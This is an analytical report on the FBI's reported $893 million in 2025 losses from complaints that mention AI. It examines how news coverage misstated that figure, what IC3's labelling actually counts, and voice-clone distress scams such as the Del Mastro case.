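# The FBI's June 2026 warning about AI scams and the $893 million in reported losses

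## What the FBI said, and how it was reported in June 2026

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the main federal police agency of the United States, runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where the public can report online fraud and other cybercrime. IC3 passes some complaints to investigators, sometimes helps freeze stolen money, and publishes an annual count of the complaints it receives, the Internet Crime Report. In June 2026 several news outlets, citing the FBI, reported that scams using artificial intelligence (AI) were becoming more dangerous. The figure they gave, $893 million in losses during 2025, came from the latest Internet Crime Report.

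The coverage often mentions two techniques, voice cloning and deepfakes. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate AI speech that sounds like them. A deepfake is an image, video or recording generated or altered by AI so that someone appears to do or say something they never did. A scammer might use a cloned voice to call a parent and pose as a daughter in trouble, or send a fan a deepfake video in which a television actor seems to declare his love.

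The coverage conflated three things. The first was the annual report, which the FBI released on 6 April. The second was two remarks that an FBI official, Michael Machtinger, made to the Wall Street Journal, most likely in late May. The third, if it exists, was a public service announcement (PSA). PSAs are numbered, dated notices on IC3's website in which the FBI describes a threat and tells people how to protect themselves and where to report it.

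It matters which of these the FBI produced. A PSA on AI scams in June would suggest that the bureau had seen something that spring and wanted the public to know at once. The annual report can't be read that way, because it counts complaints from the year before. A remark to a reporter is even weaker evidence, since an official may only be answering a question.

### Earlier FBI warnings

Official warnings about AI in fraud go back at least to 3 December 2024, when the FBI published *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*. The public service announcement said that AI reduces the time and effort needed to deceive people, and that it can remove human errors that might otherwise reveal a fraud, such as a foreign sender's bad grammar. It covered text, images, audio and video in turn, and described nearly every kind of scam in the June 2026 stories. Its examples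 included short clips in a loved one's voice asking for money in an emergency, fake pictures of celebrities promoting counterfeit goods, fake credentials for police officers and bankers, and live video calls with people posing as company executives or law enforcement.

The FBI came back to the subject several times before the 2025 figures appeared:

- In a PSA of 15 May 2025 the FBI advised people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, while conceding that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical". It added that AI-generated content had advanced so far that people often could not identify it.
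- The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), of 19 December, concerned people who since 2023 had posed as White House, Cabinet and state officials and as members of Congress. Their targets included the officials' own relatives and acquaintances.
- With the ABA Foundation, a bankers' charity, the bureau also put out an infographic on how to spot deepfake scams.

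By the spring of 2026, the FBI had described the methods and admitted that a careful listener might not hear the difference, but it had not yet published a figure for the losses.

### The report of April 2026

The $893 million figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). According to *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, a story on the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, the FBI issued the press release on Monday 6 April, and this was the first time in the report's 25-year history that it had counted AI-related complaints separately. The FBI received 22,364 such complaints. The press release, which ran in local media as *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*, gives totals of 1,008,597 complaints of every kind, up from 859,532 in 2024, and nearly $21 billion in losses. AI-related complaints therefore made up about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

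The FBI's press release gave AI more prominence than those shares suggest. Its opening sentence listed cryptocurrency and AI as "among the costliest" subjects of complaint. The title went further, and a local paper, Banner Press, reprinted it with the text as *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026). "Billions" is accurate for cryptocurrency, which had more than $11 billion in reported losses, but the total for AI was under $1 billion.

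In April, the FBI came close to warning that AI scams were getting more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the bureau's report as saying that synthetic content was becoming "increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make", which "potentially" helps criminals to succeed. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) quotes the report's introduction, in which Jose Perez, operations director of the FBI's criminal and cyber branch, wrote that cyber threats would "continue to evolve" as the world took up technologies such as AI. These are general statements about where the technology is heading, and neither is based on a comparison of AI fraud in 2025 with AI fraud in 2024. The report's new AI category could not provide that comparison because it had no data for an earlier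 year.

Journalists covered all of this straight away. *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), published on 7 April by the California television station KTVU, said cautiously that the FBI's report "offers a hint" at how much criminals had stolen with AI's help. The story listed voice clones, fake social media profiles, forged identity documents and bogus videos of public figures or loved ones. It also repeated the bureau's advice to "Take a Beat", the name of an FBI campaign that asks people to pause before they hand over money or personal information.

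*AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, from the Australian outlet iTnews, gave a good account of the $893 million figure. It explained that the figure came from complaints that "referenced" AI, and that the FBI thought the true figures might be higher. Coverage in June often failed to make these points clear.

### From an interview to a warning

The Wall Street Journal covered the report in an article dated 26 May, seven weeks after the report's release. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) said in *FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report* that he had only just seen the report, and on 27 May one of his readers complained that his link led to the Journal's paywall. Both details fit the article's date. The Journal probably interviewed Machtinger, the deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, for this article, though the outlets that later repeated his words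 gave no date for the interview.

The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026) repeats two of Machtinger's remarks. He told the Journal that fraudulent messages made with AI "can look very official and very legitimate", even to people with the best training. He also urged victims to report what had happened, because doing so might help them and spare other people the same crime.

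Machtinger's two remarks were the only new material from the FBI in the June stories. The first was about how convincing the fakes are, and it went no further than the bureau's May 2025 PSA. The second was an appeal for complaints. Machtinger did not say in either remark that the danger was growing.

People outside the FBI did predict that the problem would get worse. The Independent repeated a prediction from the Journal by Jake Braun, who directs the Cyber Policy Initiative at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy: "these are the lowest number of AI complaints we are ever going to see." Judson Dressler of Resilience, a cyber risk company, said government impersonation had grown from clumsy calls about gift cards into something much harder to dismiss. Erin West, who founded the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, had told the broadcaster KGO that voice cloning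 was "only getting worse". The Independent's headline was accurate on this point, because it attributed the forecast of worse to come to "experts".

The Independent's story was out by the early afternoon of 6 June, New York time. It was largely a compilation. To the annual report and the Journal's interviews the paper added victims' stories from Good Morning America and Fox News, a Wired report on an invented political influencer, a podcast host's comment from March, a Consumer Reports petition and some advice from a credit union. This made it far more vivid than anything in the April coverage. It also brought in several errors of fit:

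- The paper called the document "the first report of its kind" and a "new" one. The FBI has published such reports for a quarter of a century, only the AI category was new, and by then it was two months old.
- It reported 31,000 complaints from people under 20, up 74% in a year, in the middle of a story about AI. Those cannot be AI complaints, because the FBI counted only 22,364 of them for all ages together. The same goes for its figure of more than 32,000 complaints about government impersonation.
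- A woman in Ohio who lost $1.5 million to fake FBI agents stands near the top of the story, and a picture caption puts her case down to deepfakes and voice cloning. Nothing in the paper's own account of the case involves AI.

These figures may all be correct, but their placement makes the group of AI victims look larger and younger than the one the FBI counted.

About four hours later, Omar Sohail (2026) rewrote the story for the technology site Wccftech in *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*, naming The Independent as his source. In his version, Machtinger's remark is about impersonating someone's voice, which fits rather oddly with the words "look very official". He turned the Ohio woman's case into an example of what AI enables and kept the teenagers in the story. His heading for the losses called them "just the tip of the iceberg", though the FBI had said only that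 its count might be too low.

Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026) appeared on 8 June. The company sells security software, and the article ends with an advertisement for its own scam checker. The writer, Pieter Arntz, gave the exact total, $893,346,472, and the exact number of complaints, neither of which was in The Independent. He left out the teenagers and the Ohio case. He also made clear that the total covered only reported losses.

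Arntz's attributions are less careful. The Independent quotes Machtinger only from "can look" onward and uses its own words, "AI-created fraudulent communications", before that. The Malwarebytes article puts those words inside the quotation marks. Arntz may have found the full sentence in the Journal, in which case his quotation is accurate.

Arntz's treatment of Dressler is harder to excuse, because it made a private consultant's view of how the threat had grown read as the FBI's. Arntz wrote that the FBI and financial institutions counted government impersonation among "their biggest concerns", and that it had evolved from crude calls about gift cards into operations that combine faked caller ID, stolen agency logos and AI-generated audio and video of officials. This repeats Dressler's account, with the items in the same order, but doesn't name him. Malwarebytes also credited the tip about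 limiting the voice and video one posts online to "government agencies and financial institutions", though The Independent had credited it to Navy Federal Credit Union. That change did little damage, since the FBI had given much the same advice in December 2024.

The description of the money drifted as well:

| Date (2026) | Source | What the $893 million was |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | FBI press release, as reported by PYMNTS | losses in "AI-related complaints" |
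| 7 April | KTVU | losses to "AI-related scams" |
| 6 June | The Independent | losses to "AI-generated scams" |
| 6 June | Sohail | "AI-fueled scams" |
| 8 June | Malwarebytes | losses to "AI-powered scams" |

A scam that AI generated is a narrower thing than a complaint in which somebody mentions AI. The FBI had counted mentions.

### Was there a PSA in June?

UNILAD Tech, a technology news site, reported on 16 June that the FBI had "issued a PSA". The Independent, Sohail and Malwarebytes had not mentioned one. If UNILAD Tech is right, the FBI made a formal announcement that the other three missed or that came out after they wrote.

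The bureau puts the date in the number of each PSA, so a June notice would be easy to recognise. Notice I-061526-PSA is dated the day before UNILAD Tech's story, but it is not about AI. The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) describes how criminals befriend people, usually older people, persuade them to put money into a fake trading platform, and send a courier to collect cash, for instance when a bank has refused a suspicious transfer.

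A second June notice has even less to do with AI scams. *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), which the FBI issued on 26 June with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, deals with phishing by Russian intelligence officers. On 22 August it was the oldest of the five public alerts on IC3's home page. The four newer ones concerned people posing as IC3, attacks on water systems, swatting (false emergency calls meant to send armed police to someone's home) and the theft of explicit images. This list rules out a general warning about AI scams between 27 June and 10 August.

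The evidence for 1 to 25 June is weaker. Searches for notices from those days return the courier PSA and nothing on AI, but searches can miss pages and can't replace IC3's full list for the year. On 20 July, in a PSA about scammers who pose as IC3 staff and circulate deepfake videos of a senior FBI leader, the FBI pointed readers to four earlier announcements on similar scams. These include the December 2024 PSA on generative AI but nothing from June 2026. This is only weak evidence that the FBI issued no AI notice in that period, because the list also omits the notices of May and December 2025.

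No June PSA on AI scams has come to light, and UNILAD Tech is the only source found for the claim that the FBI issued one. Officials were talking about fraud that week. On 15 June the Federal Trade Commission, the government's consumer protection agency, announced that people had reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025 (FTC, 2026). The FBI's Detroit office started a "Take a Beat" campaign for Michigan residents on 17 June, according to a listing of FBI releases on Newsroom America, but that was a day too late to be UNILAD Tech's source, and a field office's campaign is not a PSA.

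The term was most likely used loosely. Someone who had read that the FBI "has bolstered its resources" on IC3's website, as The Independent put it, and who had a quotation from an FBI official could easily call all of it a public service announcement. Confusion with the courier notice is also possible, or with the December 2024 PSA, whose contents match the June stories better than anything the FBI is known to have issued in June.

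In PSAs after June, the FBI wrote about AI only as part of particular frauds, starting with the July notice on fake IC3 staff. *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), published on 17 September, describes at length scams that reach victims mostly by phone, and has two sentences on the use of AI to appear as an official on a video call. *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), published on 15 October, was closest to the warning readers saw in June. In it, the FBI stated that realistic AI-generated voices, images and messages make schemes involving fake candidates and campaigns harder to detect and victims more likely to lose money.

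## What the $893 million figure counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* defines an AI-related complaint as one in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." A complaint can meet this definition without proof that the criminal used AI or that the victim would otherwise have kept the money.

### How a complaint gets its label

People file complaints through a form on IC3's website. According to FBI guidance, the form asks for account details, the dates and amounts of payments, the total loss, whatever the person knows about the criminal, and "specific details on what happened". A mention of AI would most likely appear in that last part. IC3 encourages people to file even if they are unsure whether their complaint qualifies, and has them confirm that what they write is correct to the best of their knowledge. The complaints are therefore allegations,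 mostly from people who saw only one side of the crime.

The FBI then assigns each complaint a single crime type from a list of 26, which runs from investment fraud to botnets (networks of hijacked computers). This hides some overlap between types. A fraud that starts as an online courtship and ends with the victim's savings on a fake trading platform could count as a romance scam or an investment scam, but the FBI has to pick one. The FBI's definition of "Confidence/Romance" also includes the grandparent scam, so a call in a grandchild's cloned voice belongs under that type.

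The FBI labels some complaints "AI related" in addition to classifying them by crime type. It calls such labels descriptors and uses two others, for cryptocurrency and for crimes against children. One complaint can have several descriptors. The FBI says a descriptor generally concerns "the medium or tool used to facilitate crime" and is used only for tracking.

That general explanation is narrower than the definition of the AI label because it would exclude complaints in which AI was only part of the sales pitch. The FBI doesn't say which one its staff follow, or whether they find the references by reading complaints or searching for keywords.

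The adjusted loss is the amount recorded for a complaint after any review. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but almost 3,000 arrive a day, so many probably get only a brief look. The FBI removes duplicate losses and converts foreign currencies where possible, and warns that its figures may change as investigations continue. It does not explain whether it subtracts money that banks freeze.

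IC3's brochure leaves AI off its list of the ten costliest crime types because AI is a label rather than a crime type. At $893 million, it would have ranked sixth, between romance scams at $929 million and government impersonation at $798 million. That comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the FBI's overall total already includes the AI-related losses, mostly under the crime types on that list. Adding them to the total would count the money twice.

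The FBI doesn't follow its own definition consistently. It accurately heads its two tables "AI References", but calls the chapter around them "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime". In the text, it describes romance losses as having "a likely AI-nexus" and attributes the business email losses to scams "involving AI". The June headlines about AI-generated and AI-powered scams went further than the FBI did, but the FBI's wording had already implied that AI was involved.

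The American share of the $893 million is unknown, though some of those headlines also described the victims as Americans. IC3 takes complaints from anywhere, and in 2025 it received them from more than 200 countries besides the United States. Those complaints accounted for almost $1.6 billion, or about 8% of all losses reported to IC3 that year. The FBI gives no separate figure for AI-related losses abroad.

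### Where the losses were

AI-related complaints accounted for 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in losses reported to IC3 in 2025. The table breaks them down by crime type. The FBI published the complaint counts and losses, and the averages and the last two rows before the total are calculated from those figures.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average AI-related loss | Average loss, all complaints of the type |
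|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (BEC) | 135 | $30.3m | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5m | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance | 626 | $19.0m | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8m | $15,600 | $19,500 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Phishing | 803 | $10.3m | $12,800 | $1,100 |
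| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| 17 other types | 3,083 | $46.2m | $15,000 | $14,000 |
| No listed type | 8,868 | $94.8m | $10,700 | $2,400 |
| **Total** | **22,364** | **$893.3m** | **$39,900** | **$20,700** |

Investment scams make up 71% of AI-related losses. Business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal hijacks or imitates a business contact to redirect a payment, is second at 3%. Tech support scams, in which the criminal poses as a helpdesk, and romance scams account for about 2% each.

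Most of the AI-related losses came from fake investments, very often involving cryptocurrency. Government impersonation accounted for less than 1%, and the FBI puts losses to distress scams at a little over $5 million. Most readers would have gotten a different impression from the coverage, which featured AI clones of people's daughters and fake federal agents.

The FBI says investment scammers use AI chat software to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and AI-generated video and voices of well-known people to endorse the scheme. It doesn't break down the $632 million for investment scams or the $893 million total by technique, so readers can't work out from its report how much people lost to deepfakes or to text written by a chatbot.

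Counting complaints instead of dollars gives a different ranking. Extortion is second only to investment fraud, with 1,764 complaints, although its losses were just $2.9 million. Another 763 complaints concerned harassment or stalking. The FBI also labeled 214 AI-related complaints as crimes against children. Their combined losses of $9,866 don't measure the harm.

The figure has a similar problem with employment fraud. The FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices in online job interviews and says they generally seem to want access to an employer's computer network. The cost of such a break-in may never appear as a loss on an IC3 form, so $893 million is a poor measure of crimes like these, even if the count is accurate.

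### Why the average is so high

The average loss was about $39,900 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 for all complaints. This difference alone doesn't show that using AI in a scam nearly doubles the victim's loss.

Most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams cause large losses whatever tools the criminals use, and they make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without the investment cases, the two averages fall to about $14,500 and $13,100, a difference of 11%.

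Suppose the AI-related group kept its mix of cases, with 19% involving investment, but every case had an ordinary loss of $118,500 for investment or $13,100 for everything else. The average would then be about $33,600. So roughly two-thirds of the gap between $20,700 and $39,900 would remain even if a mention of AI made no difference to the size of a loss.

The remaining third is harder to interpret. In investment fraud, complaints that mention AI have losses 22% higher than average. In romance scams their losses are 24% lower than average, and in tech support scams they are also lower. If AI reliably got more money out of each victim, one would expect higher losses in all three types.

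The high BEC average comes from 135 complaints, so a few very large transfers could have produced it. Losses are very uneven, so medians would help, but the FBI does not publish them. Among complainants aged 60 or over, for example, about 6% lost more than $100,000, while the average loss was $38,500.

None of these averages can show whether AI helps criminals find more victims. If an AI tool doubled the number of people who fell for a scam but left the average loss unchanged, these averages would stay the same.

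### Losses by age

The FBI gives AI figures for only two age groups. One of them, people aged 60 or over, filed 3,143 AI-related complaints with losses of $352.5 million, which is 14% of all AI-related complaints and 39% of the losses. Their losses averaged about $112,200 per complaint, compared with about $28,100 for all other AI-related complaints. Investment fraud probably explains much of the difference, since it was by far the largest source of losses for older people across all their complaints, but the FBI doesn't break down their AI-related complaints by crime type.

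The $352.5 million probably understates this group's losses, even counting only losses reported to the FBI, because complainants don't have to give their age. About 22% of all complaints in 2025 didn't include one.

Older people mention AI less often than others do, with the label appearing on 1.6% of their complaints and 2.4% of the rest. They may encounter AI less often or be less likely to recognise it, and the count does not distinguish between these explanations.

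AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans, repeated the $352 million figure correctly. In describing the AI-related scams, it listed voice cloning in "family in distress" calls first and deepfakes in investment schemes second, although the investment schemes caused far larger losses.

Complainants aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints and reported $126,391 in losses. This is the closest figure the FBI gives for AI scams on teenagers.

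The FBI reported that complaints of all kinds from people aged 60 or over rose by 37% in 2025, to 201,266, and that their losses rose by 59%, to $7.748 billion. *FBI Says U.S. Cybercrime Losses Near $21 Billion in 2025*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, mistakenly gave 37% as the rise in losses. The figures are easy to confuse because 37% is also the group's share of all losses, which is how CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) correctly used it.

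TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts older people's share of reported losses at 60%, apparently mistaking the 59% growth in their losses for a share. *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), from the security news site SecureWorld, gives the correct growth rate but attributes the whole $7.748 billion to distress scams and tech support fraud. That sum covers older people's reported losses from every type of crime, and tech support fraud made up about $1 billion of it.

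### Totals that don't match

The 26 crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million in losses. That leaves 8,868 complaints, or 40% of the AI-related total, and $94.8 million in losses without a listed type.

Under the FBI's rules, every AI-related complaint should appear somewhere in the table. An analyst can add a descriptor only after choosing a crime type, and complaints that fit no other type go under "Other."

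The listed types also leave out 24% of complaints overall, covering 768,452 of 1,008,597. The gap is larger for AI-related complaints, of which the breakdown covers only three-fifths. About 11% of AI-related losses have no listed type, compared with 3% of losses overall. The FBI gives no reason for the gap.

The FBI's figures also don't match for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI chapter lists 7,623 of these complaints, with losses of $658.7 million, while the cryptocurrency chapter lists 8,712, with losses of $741.6 million. Both counts should cover the same complaints.

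The two problems may be connected, though this is a guess. The FBI may have drawn the smaller total only from complaints with a listed crime type, and the larger one from every complaint with both labels. The difference between the totals, 1,089 complaints and $82.9 million, would then fit within the gap of 8,868 complaints and $94.8 million. On either count, cryptocurrency is involved in a larger share of AI-related losses (74% or 83%) than of losses across all complaints (54%).

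The tables also confirm that the FBI published no AI count for earlier years. In its three-year comparison for older complainants, the AI row has asterisks for 2023 and 2024, which mean that the bureau did not record the label then. Some complaints from those years must have mentioned AI, but the FBI either never went back to count them or never published the result.

### Why the figure may be too low

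Many victims never report to the FBI. CyberScoop pointed out that the bureau's report relies entirely on what people submit, and that the number who don't report is unknown. An investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, published in Fortune as *'What a fool I was'* (2026), gives some idea of why people stay silent. The reporters interviewed 58 people in the United States who had lost money to online scams. Many said that friends and family ridiculed them and that police were dismissive. A widower they call Simon, who lost $800,000 in a scam involving a fictitious woman, was too ashamed to tell most of his family. He tried to report the crime to his local police and the FBI, but said nothing came of it.

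The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has tried to account for unreported losses. Its method comes from its March 2026 report, *The Scam Economy*, which started from the $16.6 billion in losses reported to IC3 for 2024. In its update for 2025, the federation multiplied IC3's figures by 7.1, which it called the "most accurate available estimate of underreporting". TechSpot explained that the multiplier comes from a 2017 Bureau of Justice survey in which only about 14% of financial fraud victims had contacted federal authorities (1 divided by 0.14 is about 7.1).

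Applying this to all IC3 losses gives $148.2 billion for 2025, and applying it to the $893 million gives $6.3 billion. The $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion, although the Consumer Federation of America (2026) wrote in its press release of 28 July that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which could sound like an extra sum.

The $6.3 billion estimate is much less reliable than the overall estimate, which is itself rough. A survey of how many victims report fraud can be used to adjust the number of victims, but using it to adjust total losses assumes that victims who didn't report lost as much, on average, as those who did. That seems doubtful, since people have more reason to report losing $50,000 than $50. Applying the adjustment to AI scams also assumes that victims who didn't report would have mentioned AI just as often, and that a reporting rate from 2017 still holds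 for frauds that hardly existed then.

Estimates of the real losses vary widely with the method. According to TechSpot, some studies put the reporting rate at 4% to 5%, which would mean multiplying reported losses by 20 to 25. That would put the AI-related total between $18 billion and $22 billion, about as much as the losses from all crimes reported to IC3. For 2024, the federation's multiplier implies total losses of about $118 billion, while the Federal Trade Commission, working from its own complaints, put the real losses close to $200 billion, according to Fortune. These estimates all suggest that reported losses are a small part of the total, but they can't establish how small, especially for AI-related losses.

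The count may also be too low because victims may not know AI was involved. The FBI infers that many don't realize how much it was from the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams of every kind. SecureWorld also called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", having calculated that AI figured in less than 8% of investment losses.

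The gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion doesn't by itself show that AI use went unnoticed. The same gap would appear whether most investment scams used AI and the victims missed it, or most didn't use AI at all. It can count as evidence of hidden AI only for someone who already knows from another source that AI is common in these scams. The FBI says criminals "often" use AI but doesn't give a measurement of how common it is.

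The conclusion may well still be right. A parent who gets a call in a cloned voice usually finds out it was fake when the real child picks up the phone. Someone who exchanges messages with a false friend for three months may never learn whether a person or a program wrote them. The label is therefore probably applied more reliably to fake voices and faces than to fake text, which is where the FBI describes AI being used in bulk.

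Victims who do not realise they are being scammed are also poorly placed to notice that the scam uses AI. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up, which finds and warns victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, notified 3,780 people, 78% of whom had not realised they were being scammed.

The $893 million figure could be a large undercount. If every investment scam reported to IC3 in 2025 had involved AI, and nothing else in the count changed, AI-related losses would have been about $8.9 billion. Nobody has shown that the true figure is anywhere near that, but the FBI's data don't rule it out.

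### Why it may overstate what AI did

SecureWorld's "floor" assumes that AI was really at work in every complaint that carries the label. The site even wrote of romance scams with a "confirmed AI nexus", where the FBI had written "likely". The definition doesn't support "confirmed", because a reference to AI can get into a complaint in several ways that have nothing to do with the criminal's tools:

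- A fake trading platform may promise profits from an "AI trading bot". The victim will naturally mention the bot, which may never have existed.
- A victim may suspect AI because a voice sounded odd or a message read too smoothly, and be wrong.
- Someone may write that they asked a chatbot whether the offer was genuine.

The number of such complaints is unknown, and analysts may remove some of them. The fake trading bot matters most because investment scams account for 71% of the losses and AI is a good selling point for an investment. If a fifth of the $632 million in investment losses came from complaints in which AI was only the bait, the AI-related total would be $126 million too high. That is more than the combined AI-related losses from BEC, tech support, romance, employment and government impersonation scams.

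Intellectual property and counterfeiting is a stranger example. Only 63 AI-related complaints fall under this heading, but their losses of $10.1 million make up 38% of all reported losses from that type of crime. The FBI gives no details about these complaints. An artist's complaint that an AI company had copied their work would fit the definitions of both the AI label and the crime type, even though it involved no scam.

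Even when criminals did use AI, the FBI records the entire loss. If a complaint like Simon's mentioned AI once, the full $800,000 would go into the AI total, whether software had written every message from his fake companion or only polished a few. It would add as much to the total as 20 average complaints. The FBI also warns that its figures for recovery scams, in which someone offers to get a victim's money back for a fee, may include what the victim lost in the earlier crime.

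The $893 million figure also doesn't show how much victims would have lost without AI. In the FBI's description of a cryptocurrency investment scam, criminals contact the target by text message, social media or a dating app, and introduce supposed experts. They show the target fake profits on a fake platform, then demand taxes and fees before any withdrawal. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these operations, using trafficked people as forced labour. AI can make the conversations cheaper and the endorsements more convincing, but the false profits and invented fees don't depend on it. Without AI, some victims in 2025 would have lost the same money to the same gang, while others would have noticed bad grammar and stopped replying.

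The FBI could reduce this uncertainty with fairly little effort, because it holds the text of all 4,356 investment complaints that mention AI. Its analysts could read a few hundred of them and record whether AI was a tool the scammer used, part of the sales pitch, or something the victim only suspected. That would give a rough error rate for the complaints behind more than two-thirds of the $893 million. The bureau has not published such a check.

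## Impersonation of family members

In a distress scam, the caller poses as a relative or friend in an emergency and asks for money, and victims pay because they think they are helping. The older name, "grandparent scam", comes from calls to elderly people by someone posing as a grandchild who is in jail or has been in a car crash. In a virtual kidnapping, the caller falsely claims to be holding a family member and demands a ransom, which victims believe they must pay to prevent a murder.

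Criminals ran both frauds long before they could clone a voice, which makes it hard to tell what AI adds.

### What the victim hears

In a typical grandparent call described by the FTC, a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandson. The caller says he has wrecked the car and landed in jail, and that his grandparent can help by sending money. The grandparent has heard of such scams but pays attention because the voice sounds just like the grandson's.

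An imitated voice doesn't have to be perfect to persuade a relative. *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest* describes a call that woke Marilyn Crawford, an Ontario woman, in 2021. She heard that police had arrested her grandson Ian for stealing a car and wanted $9,000 to release him. Crawford noticed that his voice sounded slightly different, but she agreed to pay. Her family wonders whether someone had cloned it.

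Virtual kidnappers needed even less information, because they could get the daughter's name from the parent during the call. *FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller* (Jakobs, 2017) relays an account from Erik Arbuthnot, an FBI agent in Los Angeles. A parent answered the phone and heard a woman scream for help, probably on a recording. Many instinctively called out their daughter's name. A man then came on the line, used that name and pretended to be holding her.

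From then on the caller was always in a hurry and kept the parent on the phone, which stopped them from checking on the child or calling the police. He usually asked for a wire transfer to Mexico of $2,000 or less, because of legal restrictions on larger sums. Arbuthnot said most people soon found that their daughter was safe, or sensed a scam and hung up. The fraud worked on the few who had a daughter and couldn't reach her, so the callers, often prisoners in Mexico, dialled hundreds of numbers. In one FBI case, more than 80 victims in four states lost a total of over $87,000.

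KQED's *As Mexico Phone Kidnapping Scam Grows, FBI Launches 'Operation Hang Up'* describes a Los Angeles mother, whom it calls Sara, who spent nearly eight hours on such a call. During the call, her daughter texted to ask whether she had paid "it", meaning a college bill, but Sara thought she meant the ransom. Arbuthnot told KQED that victims "really believe that they heard their daughter or their son". If parents could be that sure after hearing a stranger scream, a parent's certainty is weak evidence that a later caller used a cloned voice.

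### The Del Mastro case

Deborah Del Mastro is a retired musician and actress and a Navy veteran who lives in Martinez, north-east of San Francisco. She described what happened to her on a fundraising page, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, and later in written testimony to the Senate, *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026).

At 10:22 a.m. on Thursday, 14 May 2026, Del Mastro answered a call from a local number at the breakfast table. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman sobbing in panic and telling her "Mom" how sorry she was. She had no doubt it was her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah. The man said that Sarah had witnessed a drug deal, that his boss ran a Mexican cartel, and that the cartel would kill or sell her unless Del Mastro paid $20,000.

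Del Mastro left the house still on the phone, mouthing to her husband that someone had kidnapped Sarah. For the next five and a half hours the man gave her orders, listened for other voices and threatened her family. She sent $2,000 from a Walmart and $500 from a Walgreens. In her panic she locked her keys in the car. When her husband, Paul Cicco, came to get her, the man drew him into the scam too, and Cicco sent $1,700.

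About four hours into the call, Del Mastro heard the voice again. Now sad rather than frantic, it said she was sorry and loved her mother. A second, harsher man then took over the threats. He or his partner wanted another $2,000, but the couple had only $1,200 left, which Cicco sent.

The four transfers came to $5,400, everything in the couple's savings and checking accounts. The caller then said he had released Sarah at the entrance of another Walmart, but she wasn't there. Del Mastro phoned her, and Sarah answered quietly from work. By then the money was almost certainly gone, since the recipients could collect it in cash within ten minutes.

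The San Francisco television station KGO reported the story on 24 May in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026). Good Morning America followed on 26 May, the same day as the Wall Street Journal's article on the FBI figures. The programme's written version, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026), described her as a San Francisco woman and dated the call to "earlier this month". The Independent repeated both details on 6 June, although the call had been in May.

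The Independent also used her case to illustrate the $893 million in losses, but that total can't include her money because the FBI was counting losses from 2025.

### Was it a clone?

The direct evidence is that Del Mastro twice recognised the voice as her daughter's. "It was absolutely her voice," she told the Senate's committee on ageing on 29 July (IANS, 2026). No recording or forensic analysis of the call has become public. Martinez police told KGO in May that they were investigating. Del Mastro wrote that she did not know how the caller had obtained her daughter's voice.

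Everything else about the call is inference. Erin West of Operation Shamrock told KGO that scammers can clone someone's voice from a few seconds of audio, but she was describing the technology, not this call.

Public descriptions of the case grew more certain anyway. Leib's headline read "suspected AI", but a photo caption in the same story read "AI-generated kidnap scam". The Independent said near the top of its story that a scammer "used AI" and further down that a clone was likely. The Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), the web page for the July hearing, lists Del Mastro as "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on her case, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), calls it "a clear case". An AI wrote the entry's summary from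 press reports, and the OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views.

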